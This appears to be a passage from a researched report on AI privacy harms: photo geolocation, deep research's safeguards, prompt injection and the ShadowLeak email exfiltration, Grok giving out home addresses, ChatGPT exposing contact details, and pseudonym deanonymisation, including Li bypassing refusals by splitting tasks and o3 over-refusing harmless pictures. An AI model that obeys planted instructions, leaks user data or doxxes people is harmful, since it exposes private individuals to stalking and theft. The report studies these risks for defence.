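Shi and colleagues separately measured the effect of web search and the way of asking by keeping the model and pictures the same. When they only asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.62% of the pictures within a kilometre. Web search raised this to 11.05%, and the full GeoTrace procedure raised it to 16.95%. Search alone did not help at 25 km, where the figure went from 39.24% to 37.52%. A search engine can confirm which branch of a shop has a car park next to it, but it is less useful for deciding whether hills are in Spain or Chile.

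A developer who tested GPT-5-mini with a plain question and no search would therefore have reported less than half of what it could do. The figures are also likely to be too low for the best models of October 2026, because both models in the GeoTrace test are small and inexpensive, and the DoxBench results end with GPT-5. Anthropic's September test got a similar result from newer models, but with their tools switched off. A reasonable estimate is that a determined user with an inexpensive model could locate about one in four ordinary outdoor pictures to within a kilometre. The share is probably much higher for pictures with a readable sign and much lower for pictures of a plain back garden.

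### Coarser answers and refusals

A developer could let a model name the city but not the street. Mendes and colleagues, who published GPTGeoChat in 2024, studied this kind of control in conversations about where a picture was taken. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as stressing the importance of regulating disclosure at different geographic levels. The advantage over a refusal is that a tourist would still get a partial answer.

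In the GeoTrace results, Gemini 3 Flash places a quarter of pictures within a kilometre. If it followed such a limit perfectly, those pictures would become harder to exploit, but it would still place more than half of all pictures within 25 km. That may be enough protection for someone whose city is already on her profile, but not for a woman who has moved to another city to get away from a former partner, because she needs to hide the city itself. The limit would also withhold many answers that honest users want, such as the name of a church or of the restaurant in an old holiday picture. A journalist checking where a video of an attack was filmed needs to know the street.

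Luo and colleagues tested the stricter option, refusal. They gave three models a standing instruction that described the three privacy levels and told the models to refuse to locate such pictures. They then counted how often each model still gave a location for sensitive and for harmless pictures.

| Model | Most private pictures, before and after | Harmless pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|
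| o3 | 88% → 0% | 100% → 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% → 10% | 98% → 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 54% | 100% → 98% |

None of the three models managed both to withhold the locations of private pictures and to keep locating harmless ones. o3 stopped locating the most private pictures but also refused about two thirds of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 rarely refused harmless pictures, but it still gave a location for more than half of the most private ones. Gemini came closest to a usable compromise.

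How bad o3's result is depends on what share of users have bad intentions. If it is one in a thousand, o3 would refuse roughly 680 honest users with harmless pictures for every stalker it stopped. The company would get many complaints from the honest users, but no feedback from the people it protected. Better instructions or training could improve the trade-off, since o3 was following a simple prompt and not a trained safeguard. But a picture of a house looks the same whether the user is a burglar or the owner's daughter, so a safeguard that judges by the picture will always refuse some honest users.

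Luo and colleagues also tested a separate filter, Llama Guard 4, which Meta offers for screening unsafe requests. It labelled all the pictures and questions safe. The refusals that some models already give don't seem very firm either. When the team asked GPT-4o to reason about the clues first, it gave a location for 73.8% of the pictures it had previously left unanswered, and 11.6% of that group were hits. It's unclear how many of the original non-answers were refusals on privacy grounds and how many only suggested that the user look elsewhere, but GPT-4o was able to locate some of those pictures.

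Both defences also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download certain models and run them on their own hardware, writing standing instructions that leave out any limit. These models are weaker but can still locate some photographs. In the PRIV-LOC tests, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters placed 36% of the GPTGeoChat images within a kilometre. On DoxBench, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered for 89% of the pictures and scored hits on 7.49%, slightly more than the Mechanical Turk workers did.

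Refusals can still be useful. Setting up a large model takes some skill and either expensive hardware or a rented server, and much of the concern about ChatGPT is that it requires neither. If the most popular chatbots refused, locating a photograph would again take some of that effort. Refusals would do little against a surveillance company or a stalker who is good with computers.

### Editing the picture before posting it

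People can help protect the location of a picture they post by blurring or covering revealing details, whichever model a stranger later uses. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, blurring by hand cut the average success rate of three models from about 37% to 10.56%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still located a quarter of the pictures. Covering one clue may not be enough, because a photograph usually contains several. When the team covered a distinctive steel cross in a picture from Suzhou, o3 could still name the city but no longer the church. Covering the main clue in a picture from Cleveland made no difference, because o3 worked out the position from the waterfront and some railway tracks.

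Adding visual noise to the whole picture is a worse way to hide the location. Luo's team used moderate noise to make o3 misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which led it to the wrong location. More noise sometimes made o3 more accurate again, because it stopped relying on the signs and used other clues. More targeted noise, tested on just five pictures, reduced the hit rate to zero, but it also left o3 and Gemini unable to answer simple questions about the same pictures, such as what a road sign said.

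Two newer methods plant false clues instead. GeoCloak, by Xu and colleagues, uses o3 to find details that suggest a picture's location, then picks a small, informative one. Image-editing software makes three versions of the picture by removing the detail, replacing it or adding something misleading. GeoCloak keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest from its original guess. The team tested it on 172 DoxBench pictures, none from the two levels that show private homes, and on 600 street-view pictures from 60 cities.

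On the DoxBench pictures, GPT-5 named the right city for 32.16% of the originals and 9.46% of the edited versions. It named the right street for 13.45% and 3.14%. GPT-5 was not used to choose the edits, so its drop is better evidence that they work than the similar drop for o3, which was. The edits also worked against models that anyone can download. Llama 4's share of correct cities fell from 16.57% to 2.94%, and a Qwen model's from 12.57% to 1.18%. The street-view pictures were harder to protect. Gemini 2.5 Pro still named the right city for 26.38% of them after editing, down from 67.33%.

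Xu and colleagues found that adding a false clue to a picture hid its location better than removing a real one. From the unedited pictures, o3, acting as the attacker, correctly identified 28.64% of cities and 13.37% of streets. Always removing a clue lowered these figures to 22.13% and 11.86%, while always adding a false one lowered them to 13.24% and 4.86%. In one example, they removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a picture of Columbus, Ohio, and the model still named Columbus from what was left. When they added a plaque to José Martí, the Cuban writer, it chose Coral Gables, Florida.

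Shi and colleagues came to the same conclusion with a method called GeoShift. It picks a false location with a similar climate, landscape and building density, then alters a few small details to suggest that location. It may also add a faint watermark naming the false location. In the San Diego picture, GeoShift renamed the ship, replaced the American flag with an Australian one and changed "California" on the sign to "Australia". The attacking model then placed the picture in Sydney.

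Against GeoTrace, GeoShift reduced the share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometre of where they were taken from 25.71% to 3.81%, and raised its median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. For GPT-5-mini, the share fell from 16.95% to 2.48%, whereas just removing the clues from the pictures lowered it only to 10.86%. Compressing or resizing the edited pictures, as social media sites do, did not undo the protection.

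Hiding a picture's location costs very little money. GeoShift costs three to six cents a picture and takes between 36 and 55 seconds. GeoCloak needs three edits of about 25 seconds each on a powerful graphics processor, plus five or six queries to o3. But the owner has to send the unprotected picture to a company such as OpenAI or Google to hide its location from that company's model. To reduce this exposure, one version of GeoShift plans the edits with a Qwen model on a local computer, though it still uses Google's software to make them. This version gave weaker protection, with Gemini 3 Flash placing 9.33% of the pictures within a kilometre of their true location, and its edits were more visible.

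GeoCloak's pictures are good enough for casual use. Twenty volunteers judged 85.4% of them to be natural photographs, compared with 98.1% of untouched pictures. An ordinary image editor doesn't give the same result. When Xu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to hide the location, it changed unrelated parts of the picture and left some clues in place.

The greater drawback is that the picture becomes false. Someone who posts a view of San Diego with an Australian flag added will puzzle her friends, and nobody could later use the picture to show where she had been. If many people did this, journalists who verify photographs of wars and disasters would have to deal with far more doctored street signs. Many people would accept the change in a selfie with a street corner in the background, but the true location is often the reason for posting a picture of a protest, a car accident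 or a flat to rent.

Attackers can also adapt. When Shi and colleagues let the models name three candidate locations, Gemini 3 Flash found 9.02% of the edited pictures within a kilometre. In 35% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the picture contained something too distinctive for small edits to hide. In the other 65%, the attacking model detected contradictions among the clues and disregarded the planted ones. Shi and colleagues argue that false clues should hold up better against new models than invisible noise does, since noise works by exploiting the quirks of a particular model. That seems right about noise, but if most failures happen because the attacking model detects the false clues, better models will presumably detect more of them, and a picture posted today will still be online when those models arrive. False clues are also easier to detect when there are several pictures from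 the same place, because GeoShift may have moved each of them to a different city.

Edits also can't protect pictures that are already public, or those that friends, estate agents and local newspapers post. For new pictures, Shi and colleagues suggest a simpler tool that only warns people when a photograph is easy to locate and leaves the decision to them. A warning doesn't falsify the picture, and a cautious user can already get a similar one by asking a chatbot where her own picture was taken before she posts it. A chatbot that refused all such questions would also prevent this check.

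## Deep research: a web-search feature whose risks were tested before release

In February 2025, two months before users began working out where photographs were taken with ChatGPT, OpenAI gave it a feature called deep research, which is good at collecting scattered information from the web. A stranger who knows a woman's name might use it to find out where she lives, even without a photograph, because school newsletters, race results and company web pages may already mention her town, employer and relatives. OpenAI recognised that people could misuse the feature this way and tested for it.

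Deep research answers a question with a long report that links to its sources. Before writing, the model searches the web, reads text, images and PDF files, and changes direction when it finds something unexpected. It can also read files from the user and run code to analyse data. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025), the feature ran on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on research tasks, using another model to mark the answers against a known solution or a list of criteria.

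Deep research is a borderline case of an old feature becoming able to do new harm. ChatGPT could already search the web, and the main change was how many searches the model could usefully run in a row, but OpenAI launched deep research as a separate product with its own system card. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan got it first, and OpenAI did more testing before widening access. The card doesn't separate tests done before the first launch from later ones, so some of the published results may date from after Pro users had started using it.

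OpenAI focused its new safety work on two risks. Users might compile someone's personal information from many websites, and attackers might use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page for the model to follow.

### How harmless facts add up to a profile

Suppose a school's website names its chemistry teacher. A running club lists her name and age group in its race results, and its timetable shows that her group trains on Tuesday evenings. The local council has posted her application for a house extension online, with her address. On a fundraising page, she thanks her husband for his support while he is away on an oil rig. These are all ordinary pages, published for good reasons, but someone who reads all of them learns where the teacher lives and that her house is probably empty on Tuesday evenings.

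No page contains the fact about the empty house, so the teacher can't ask anyone to delete it. The facts also help to confirm each other. Several people may share her name, and the council's application could belong to any of them, but if the school, the club and the house are all in the same small town, the stranger can be fairly confident that the address is hers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, explain the harm with a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. On this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the sender's terms. The running club posts its timetable so that runners will turn up. A burglar who uses the timetable breaches those terms, even though the club did nothing wrong and the page is public.

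Chen and colleagues also sort personal information by how hard it is to get. Some of it, such as an email address, can be found with a plain search. Some is only implied by a text, and a language model can infer it. The rest, such as the name behind a pseudonymous account, can be found only by combining several sources, which takes a system that can plan a series of searches.

Private detectives have always been able to do this work, so its cost matters more than whether it is possible. Chen and colleagues built a program called IcebergExplorer that assembles a profile of a person from very little information, typically a name and an affiliation. They report that more than 90% of the facts were accurate, and that a profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. A fraudster could profile a company's 1,000 employees for less than $3,000, which would make it worthwhile to write each of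 them a convincing personal email.

The 90% figure measures precision, the share of reported facts that are correct. It doesn't measure how much of a person's life the program found. In the researchers' scenario, the stranger starts on a site such as Google Scholar, and academics tend to leave more on the web than people in many other jobs. The researchers also built their own system, so the result shows what a skilled programmer can achieve, which may be more than an ordinary ChatGPT user could.

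People like the chemistry teacher have few good defences. Chen and colleagues note that publishers are often unwilling to remove old pages, and suggest that websites at least make their pages harder to link to one another. They also examined prompt injection as a defence, where a person plants text on her own pages to confuse a program that tries to profile her. But developers are training their models to ignore planted instructions, so this defence will become less effective as that training improves.

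### What OpenAI tested, and what it counted as progress

OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even if it was on the web. For deep research, it revised its rules on personal data, created new training examples, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. The card lists programs that check the model's output as a safeguard against other forbidden content, but not as a privacy safeguard. Protection during a conversation therefore seems to have depended mainly on the model's refusals and the blocklist.

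OpenAI wrote a new test of whether the model followed the company's rules on personal data, using 55 handwritten prompts and 200 generated automatically. On the handwritten prompts, a version without the safeguards, which OpenAI calls "rails free", scored 0.69 and the released version scored 0.96. On the generated prompts, the scores were 0.78 and 0.98. If each prompt was marked pass or fail, failures fell from 17 to 2 on the handwritten prompts and from 44 to 4 on the generated ones.

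That is a large improvement, measured with a test designed for the new feature. But the test is a refusal evaluation, so it measures how often the model followed the rules, not how complete a profile it could have built. OpenAI also doesn't publish the prompts. A model that refuses to compile everything about the chemistry teacher might still answer separate, ordinary-looking questions about her running club, the council's planning applications and the school's staff.

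Refusing too much would also be a problem, since a journalist may need to check a politician's business interests, and a woman may want to look up a man before a first date. OpenAI measured unnecessary refusals on safety topics in general, and deep research scored 0.86, better than GPT-4o's 0.71. It published no such figure for questions about people, so the 0.96 doesn't rule out refusals of some reasonable requests.

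Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports the model's skill at finding facts about people as a gain in accuracy. The PersonQA test covers 18 categories of such facts and is meant to measure how often a model hallucinates, or makes things up. Deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. Its hallucination rate was 13%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI thought the 13% figure overstated the true rate, because the model was sometimes more up to date than the answer key. For example, it might correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the key did.

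OpenAI was right to count this as progress, since false claims about people can ruin reputations. But in the same card, OpenAI describes scattered facts such as family relationships as a privacy risk, and a model that gets them right is also more useful to a stalker. PersonQA is therefore the closest thing in the card to a test of how well the model can profile people, though a rough one. If most of its questions are about famous people, as OpenAI's example suggests, the model would probably do worse on someone who appears on only a few web pages.

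One outside tester got deep research to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting and facilitating violence. OpenAI discusses this under forbidden content, though finding the channels takes much the same skill as profiling a person. Such a list could help a reporter write an article or a potential recruit join the group.

### Planted instructions, before and after training

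Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's question and the contents of a web page as text. Each page the model opens gives an attacker another chance, so deep research was more exposed than a chatbot that read only a few search results.

OpenAI expected two kinds of harm from this. An attacker could make the model give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product to a shopper, or make it leak data. For example, a programmer might paste code into the chat containing an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another, and a planted instruction might get the model to send the key to the attacker.

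To reduce both harms, OpenAI trained the model on examples of such attacks. It tested the model against five kinds of attack before and after adding the safeguards, using text alone and material with images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| What the attack tried to make the model do | Text only, before and after | With images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a word such as "hacked" | 4.04% → 0% | 9.38% → 0% |
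| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% → 0% | 10.71% → 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% → 0.51% | 18.52% → 2.63% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% → 0% | 5.41% → 0% |
| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% → 0% | 13.51% → 0% |

Before the safeguards, attacks with images worked more often than text attacks, but OpenAI ran only 27 to 39 trials of each, compared with about 200 of each text attack. The worst result was 18.52% (5 successes in 27 trials) before the safeguards and 2.63% (1 in 38) afterwards. With so few trials, the true rate after the safeguards could be as high as about 14%. Combining all five attacks with images gives a firmer result. They succeeded in 18 of 161 trials before the safeguards and 1 of 181 afterwards, so the training clearly worked against attacks of this kind.

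All five attacks were designed to change the model's answer. None were designed to make it leak data, although OpenAI had named leaks as one of the two harms. OpenAI guarded against leaks partly through a restriction in the system around the model, which prevented deep research from constructing or visiting arbitrary web addresses.

The restriction is useful because a web address can carry information. When a customer searches an online shop for boots, the address of the results page often includes the word "boots", and the shop's server receives the whole address. Similarly, if a model adds a user's API key to the address of an attacker's site and opens the page, the attacker gets the key. A model that can't make up addresses can't leak the key this way, even if it follows the planted instruction. The restriction is therefore a stronger defence than training, provided it covers every way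 the model can open a page.

OpenAI wrote that some risk remained, and it expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its tests.

### Leaks through inboxes and search queries

Four months later, researchers found a leak of the kind OpenAI had described. By then, users could connect deep research to their email and other services. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that the security company Radware showed how an attacker could steal information from a connected Gmail account by sending its owner an email with hidden instructions. When the owner asked deep research to summarise her inbox, the model read the email, followed the instructions and sent personal details to the attacker's server, even if she hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything.

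The model sent the details by opening a web address that contained them, which OpenAI's restriction was supposed to prevent. It is unclear why it didn't. The email connection may have come with different rules, or the original restriction may have been narrower than the card suggests. The February card discusses web pages and files that a user supplies, but an inbox is a harder case because it holds far more private information than most conversations do, and anyone who knows the email address can put text into it.

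Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit it. That is only mildly reassuring, because the leak took place on OpenAI's servers and left no trace on the victim's network. The Radware researchers said the attack could also work through other connected services, such as Google Drive and Dropbox. They added that safeguards focused on what a model writes do not catch what it does covertly with its tools.

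On 17 July, between Radware's report and the fix, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) for a product that combined deep research with a browser the model could operate, a tool for running code and connections to a user's private data. OpenAI wrote that it had added further safeguards. Each of the product's abilities is useful, but an agent that can read private data, open web pages written by strangers and send information out has everything an attacker needs to leak that data.

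Deep research can leak private data without an attacker, because it may put the contents of private documents into its searches. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a report from the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes a test with a connected project-management tool. The model took login details and information about a live service from several work tickets and combined them in a single query. It also came across an instruction that the researcher had planted in an old ticket for an earlier experiment on a different product, and it seemed to start looking for a way to post a message. The researcher noted that OpenAI limited custom connections to searching and fetching, which kept the model away from tools that could change or delete data.

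Searches that reveal nothing on their own can reveal a secret together, as the separate web pages did with the chemistry teacher. Suppose a company's research agent searches for a rival's share price, then for competition law in the rival's country, and then for banks that finance takeovers. Anyone who sees all three searches can guess that the company plans to buy its rival. *MosaicLeaks* is a benchmark that measures this risk with 1,001 research tasks. Each task requires an agent to use both private business documents and the public web, and a second model then tries to work out the private information from the agent's searches alone.

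In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that research agents visit between 70 and 140 web domains for each request, with distinctive timing. Someone who can see only which sites the agent contacts, such as an internet provider or an employer, can use this pattern to infer what the user asked and something about the user, even without seeing the searches. The finding concerns agents that people run on their own computers, often for privacy. Running an agent this way keeps the user's documents away from a company such as OpenAI, but it exposes the list of sites to whoever runs the user's network.

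Developers still describe prompt injection as a risk that they can reduce but have not removed. Commenting on the Gmail flaw, OpenAI said it was continually improving its safeguards and welcomed researchers who tested them. For GPT-6 Astra, it estimated an 8.5% risk of a successful attack over 15 attempts, or about 0.6% per attempt if attempts are independent. That rate is low, but an attacker who can send a million emails doesn't need a high one. The 8.5% figure can't be compared directly with the near-zero rates of February 2025, because the later test used different attacks and counted repeated attempts.

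### Asking Grok for a home address

OpenAI had also been right to worry that people would use chatbots to find someone's private details. The clearest demonstration came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested Grok after it had apparently given X users the home address of Dave Portnoy, a well-known media entrepreneur. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports that Futurism gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts contained only a name and the word "address".

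Grok returned a correct and current home address for ten of them. For seven more it gave an address where the person had once lived, and for four it gave a correct work address. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of those with similar names. It flatly refused only once. (These counts add up to 34, so at least one of them must be approximate or overlap with another.)

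The chatbot frequently added unrequested details, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. In two cases it offered a choice between two answers, both listing names with contact details and addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests and cited privacy.

Ten of the 33 attempts succeeded with very little effort. Many of the mistakes would also be easy for a stalker to correct, because Grok often asked for more information to narrow the search, and somebody looking for a former colleague would know her employer and approximate age. The dozen wrong matches put other people at risk. A man who uses Grok to find his former partner may turn up at the house of another woman with the same name.

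Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, publish home addresses in searchable databases, which generally doesn't break US federal privacy law. Harrison Dupré points out that these databases are crowded and hard to use, whereas Grok appeared to be very good at searching them and checking the results against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records, so it seems to have done more than repeat what was already on the web. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American campaign group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) also connects the problem to data brokers and urges chatbot companies not to fuel doxxing with the brokers' data. If the brokers' databases disappeared, chatbots would have much less to find. Until then, when a chatbot refuses, a stalker at least has to do the tedious search themselves.

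Looking up an address takes less reasoning than locating a photograph, so differences in capability probably don't explain much of the gap between Grok and its rivals. Even OpenAI's deep research, without the added safeguards, broke the company's rules on nearly a third of the handwritten prompts. More likely, the other companies had trained their models to refuse and xAI had not done so effectively. Futurism gives no counts for the other chatbots, so the comparison is informal, but it is still good evidence that refusals can work against simple requests.

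xAI had also published less about its testing. In July 2025, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered the launch of the company's new model for Fortune. By December there was a model card, xAI's version of a system card, which described filters for rejecting certain classes of harmful request. Harrison Dupré found that it didn't specifically list stalking or requests for personal information among them. The company's terms of service did forbid users from violating a person's privacy, but a rule for users does nothing to make a chatbot refuse. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

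The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of harm involving AI. In *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), it classified the disclosures as an incident, not just a hazard, because it considered revealing the information itself a violation of privacy. This classification is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that anyone used one of the addresses to find a victim.

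### Old records and wrong numbers

ChatGPT has disclosed contact details despite its refusals in Futurism's test. In May 2026, the journalist Matt Novak described in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) how the chatbot had given out his address and phone number, both out of date. Ferra.ru's *ChatGPT выдал журналисту его адрес и телефон* (2026), a Russian summary of his article, reports that ChatGPT had found them in a PDF of a request he made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini withheld his phone number, though Gemini offered his public email addresses and Perplexity gave his username on a messaging service.

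One man's test isn't enough to rank the chatbots, and Grok's result doesn't show that xAI had fixed the problem. Novak is also a journalist, so a model might treat him as a public figure. Still, his case shows how a model's search can expose personal information in an obscure document. Few people would ever have opened a ten-year-old PDF of a request to a government agency, but a model that reads PDFs as easily as web pages can find the phone number in it within seconds.

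Novak himself recalled that American cities used to deliver a book of nearly everyone's address and phone number to every home, which is a fair argument against treating an address as a secret. But each phone book covered only one city, so a woman who had left a violent partner and moved to another city would not be in his copy. It also didn't list her employer or her children.

Novak was responding to an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review about chatbots that give out real people's phone numbers. Guo's article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A systematic study would be valuable because the public evidence so far comes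 mostly from journalists testing a few names.

Chatbots can also give out the phone number of someone no user was looking for. La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre* describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from people trying to reach businesses. One wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked about an order of mangoes, and a Russian cook was looking for restaurant work. In the cases where Fernando could find out how they got his number, they had mostly got it from Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case from ChatGPT.

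The callers lost some privacy too. One woman sent Fernando, a stranger, a detailed question about an intimate medical treatment, along with her name and photograph. She thought she was writing to a clinic.

Experts disagree about the cause. Google told the newspaper that the number was a hallucination. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge and Valencia, also thought this likely because the models had linked the number to so many unrelated businesses. He argued that made-up numbers are not evenly distributed, so one person may get far more calls than others. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought it more likely that the chatbots found the number on real business websites. Fernando, who has had the number only since 2021, suspects that it used to belong to a business. But an ordinary Google search for it returns nothing, which is weak evidence against Petrini's explanation.

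What Fernando can do depends on why the models give out his number. If it is on an old web page, he can ask the owner to remove it, but if the models are making it up, there is no page to correct. Petrini suggested that he ask Google and OpenAI to stop giving it out, since a phone number is personal data under European law. A filter that removes the number from answers would help in either case, although the companies would have to keep the number on file to block it.

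## Finding the people behind pseudonymous accounts

The journalists who got home addresses from Grok already had names. But a stranger can read years of comments from a pseudonymous account without knowing who wrote them. Deanonymisation means linking such an account, or an anonymous text, to the real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model with web search could do this for two thirds of the people in its main test, for a few dollars each.

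### Why a pseudonym used to be enough

Removing names from data is not enough to make people anonymous. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex. A few years later, Netflix released film ratings without its customers' names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of films could link such ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Another team found that knowing where someone was at four points in time is enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone records.

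These methods needed structured data, such as the lists of films, ratings and dates that Narayanan and Shmatikov compared, giving obscure films more weight than blockbusters. Forum comments don't have that structure. Suppose a hospital pharmacist posts under a pseudonym. In 2019 she mentions moving from Cork to Leeds, in 2021 she asks about a sick beehive, and in 2024 she complains about a conference where she presented a poster on antibiotic doses. A patient reader could probably identify her, but might first have to read several hundred comments about football. Most people with a pseudonym weren't worth that effort, which Lermen and colleagues say skilled investigators kept for high-value targets.

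Language models have reduced the skill needed even for the old, structured version of the problem. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix data and gave agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 two to eight films that a customer had rated, with some of the star ratings and dates altered. The agents had to find that customer among 1,000, using plain-language instructions and no web access. The team concluded that a strong agent can reproduce the original attack, especially when it has only a few films to match, which used to be the hardest case.

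### Scientists identified from published interviews

The first test on real anonymous text used interviews that Anthropic published on 4 December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details. The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. Very few people may have worked on that project, and they have often published a paper about it.

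Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had a reasoning model search the web for the publications. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the matches were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. The others narrowed the search to a paper's authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

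Li avoided the models' refusals by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as finding a paper from a description.

The scientists had reasons to want anonymity. Some had admitted doubting their technical skills, some had criticised colleagues, and some had described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid. Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested that it take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again.

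Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the consent terms in the notes that accompany the data and had taken no further action as of 8 January 2026.

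Consent to publication is a real defence, but a scientist can follow Anthropic's advice, leave out her name and university, and still not realise that her description of a project identifies her. The script for the general workforce interviews also included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li points out that the risk grows with time because some of the projects were still unpublished.

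Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 33 of the scientists, without splitting up the task. Their agent named 11. The team judged nine of these identifications correct and the other two wrong because details in the transcripts contradicted them. The agent refused or gave no name for the remaining 22 scientists. The paper doesn't report refusals separately, so it's unclear how much the model's safeguards contributed. The nine correct identifications are 27% of the 33 scientists and 7% of all 125. The 7% figure is the one to use for the whole release, although the team didn't try the other 92 scientists.

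Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches without asking the scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and tried to reduce this uncertainty by running it four times. It accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition removes lucky guesses but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

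### 226 of 338 Hacker News users

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who is behind each account, and pseudonymous users hide this. Lermen and colleagues therefore tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links, usernames and other details that would lead straight to the person, but left in employers, cities, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent then received this edited profile and searched the web for its owner.

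The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 targets, a recall of 67%. It named 25 wrongly and gave no name for 86. (These counts add up to 337.) Its precision was 90%, with 226 of its 251 guesses correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, and the team estimates that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

Two smaller tests on Reddit gave lower and less certain results. Among 25 users of academic forums, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice as software engineers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Once the direct identifiers were gone, many of the career posts contained only generic remarks about software jobs that could apply to thousands of people.

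### What the reasoning stage adds

A web-searching agent combines all the steps of identifying someone, so we can't tell from its score how much its success depended on the search engine. To find out, Lermen and colleagues built a second system with four separate stages and a fixed list of candidates.

In the first stage, *extract*, a language model turns a person's posts into a short profile. The pharmacist's profile might list her job, Leeds, Cork and bees. The *search* stage converts every profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's. In the *reason* stage, a model compares the shortlist with the target and picks one candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the pick. The *calibrate* stage gives each match a confidence score. An attacker who acts only on high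 scores will make fewer mistakes but also name fewer people.

The team used this system to search for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A stalker who knows a woman's name and wants to read her pseudonymous posts has the same task. For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix method to employers, cities, schools and programming languages. The table shows the share of people each method found with the confidence threshold set for 90% or 99% precision.

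| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, adding the reasoning stage raised the number of people found from about 43 to about 445, with only four or five wrong names. The versions with and without reasoning had the same candidates and neither searched the web, so better access to information can't explain the difference. This is unusually direct evidence that reasoning itself can create a harm. But in the tests on photographs, reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

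Still, the version without the reasoning stage had no model comparing one person with another, so the jump from 4.4% to 45.1% doesn't show how much the same model gains by reasoning instead of answering at once. That version also used a cruder confidence score, based on how far the best candidate was ahead of the runner-up, whereas the full version used the checking model's own estimate. Some of the gain must therefore come from better judgement about which matches to trust.

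The team separated these effects in another experiment. They split the comment histories of Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and tried to match 5,000 of the earlier halves to the right later halves in a pool of 10,000. At 99% precision, search alone matched 16.0%. Letting a model choose from the search's shortlist raised this to 20.3%, and having a model also rank the proposed matches by comparing them in pairs raised it to 38.4%. Most of the improvement came from judging which matches were reliable rather than from picking better candidates.

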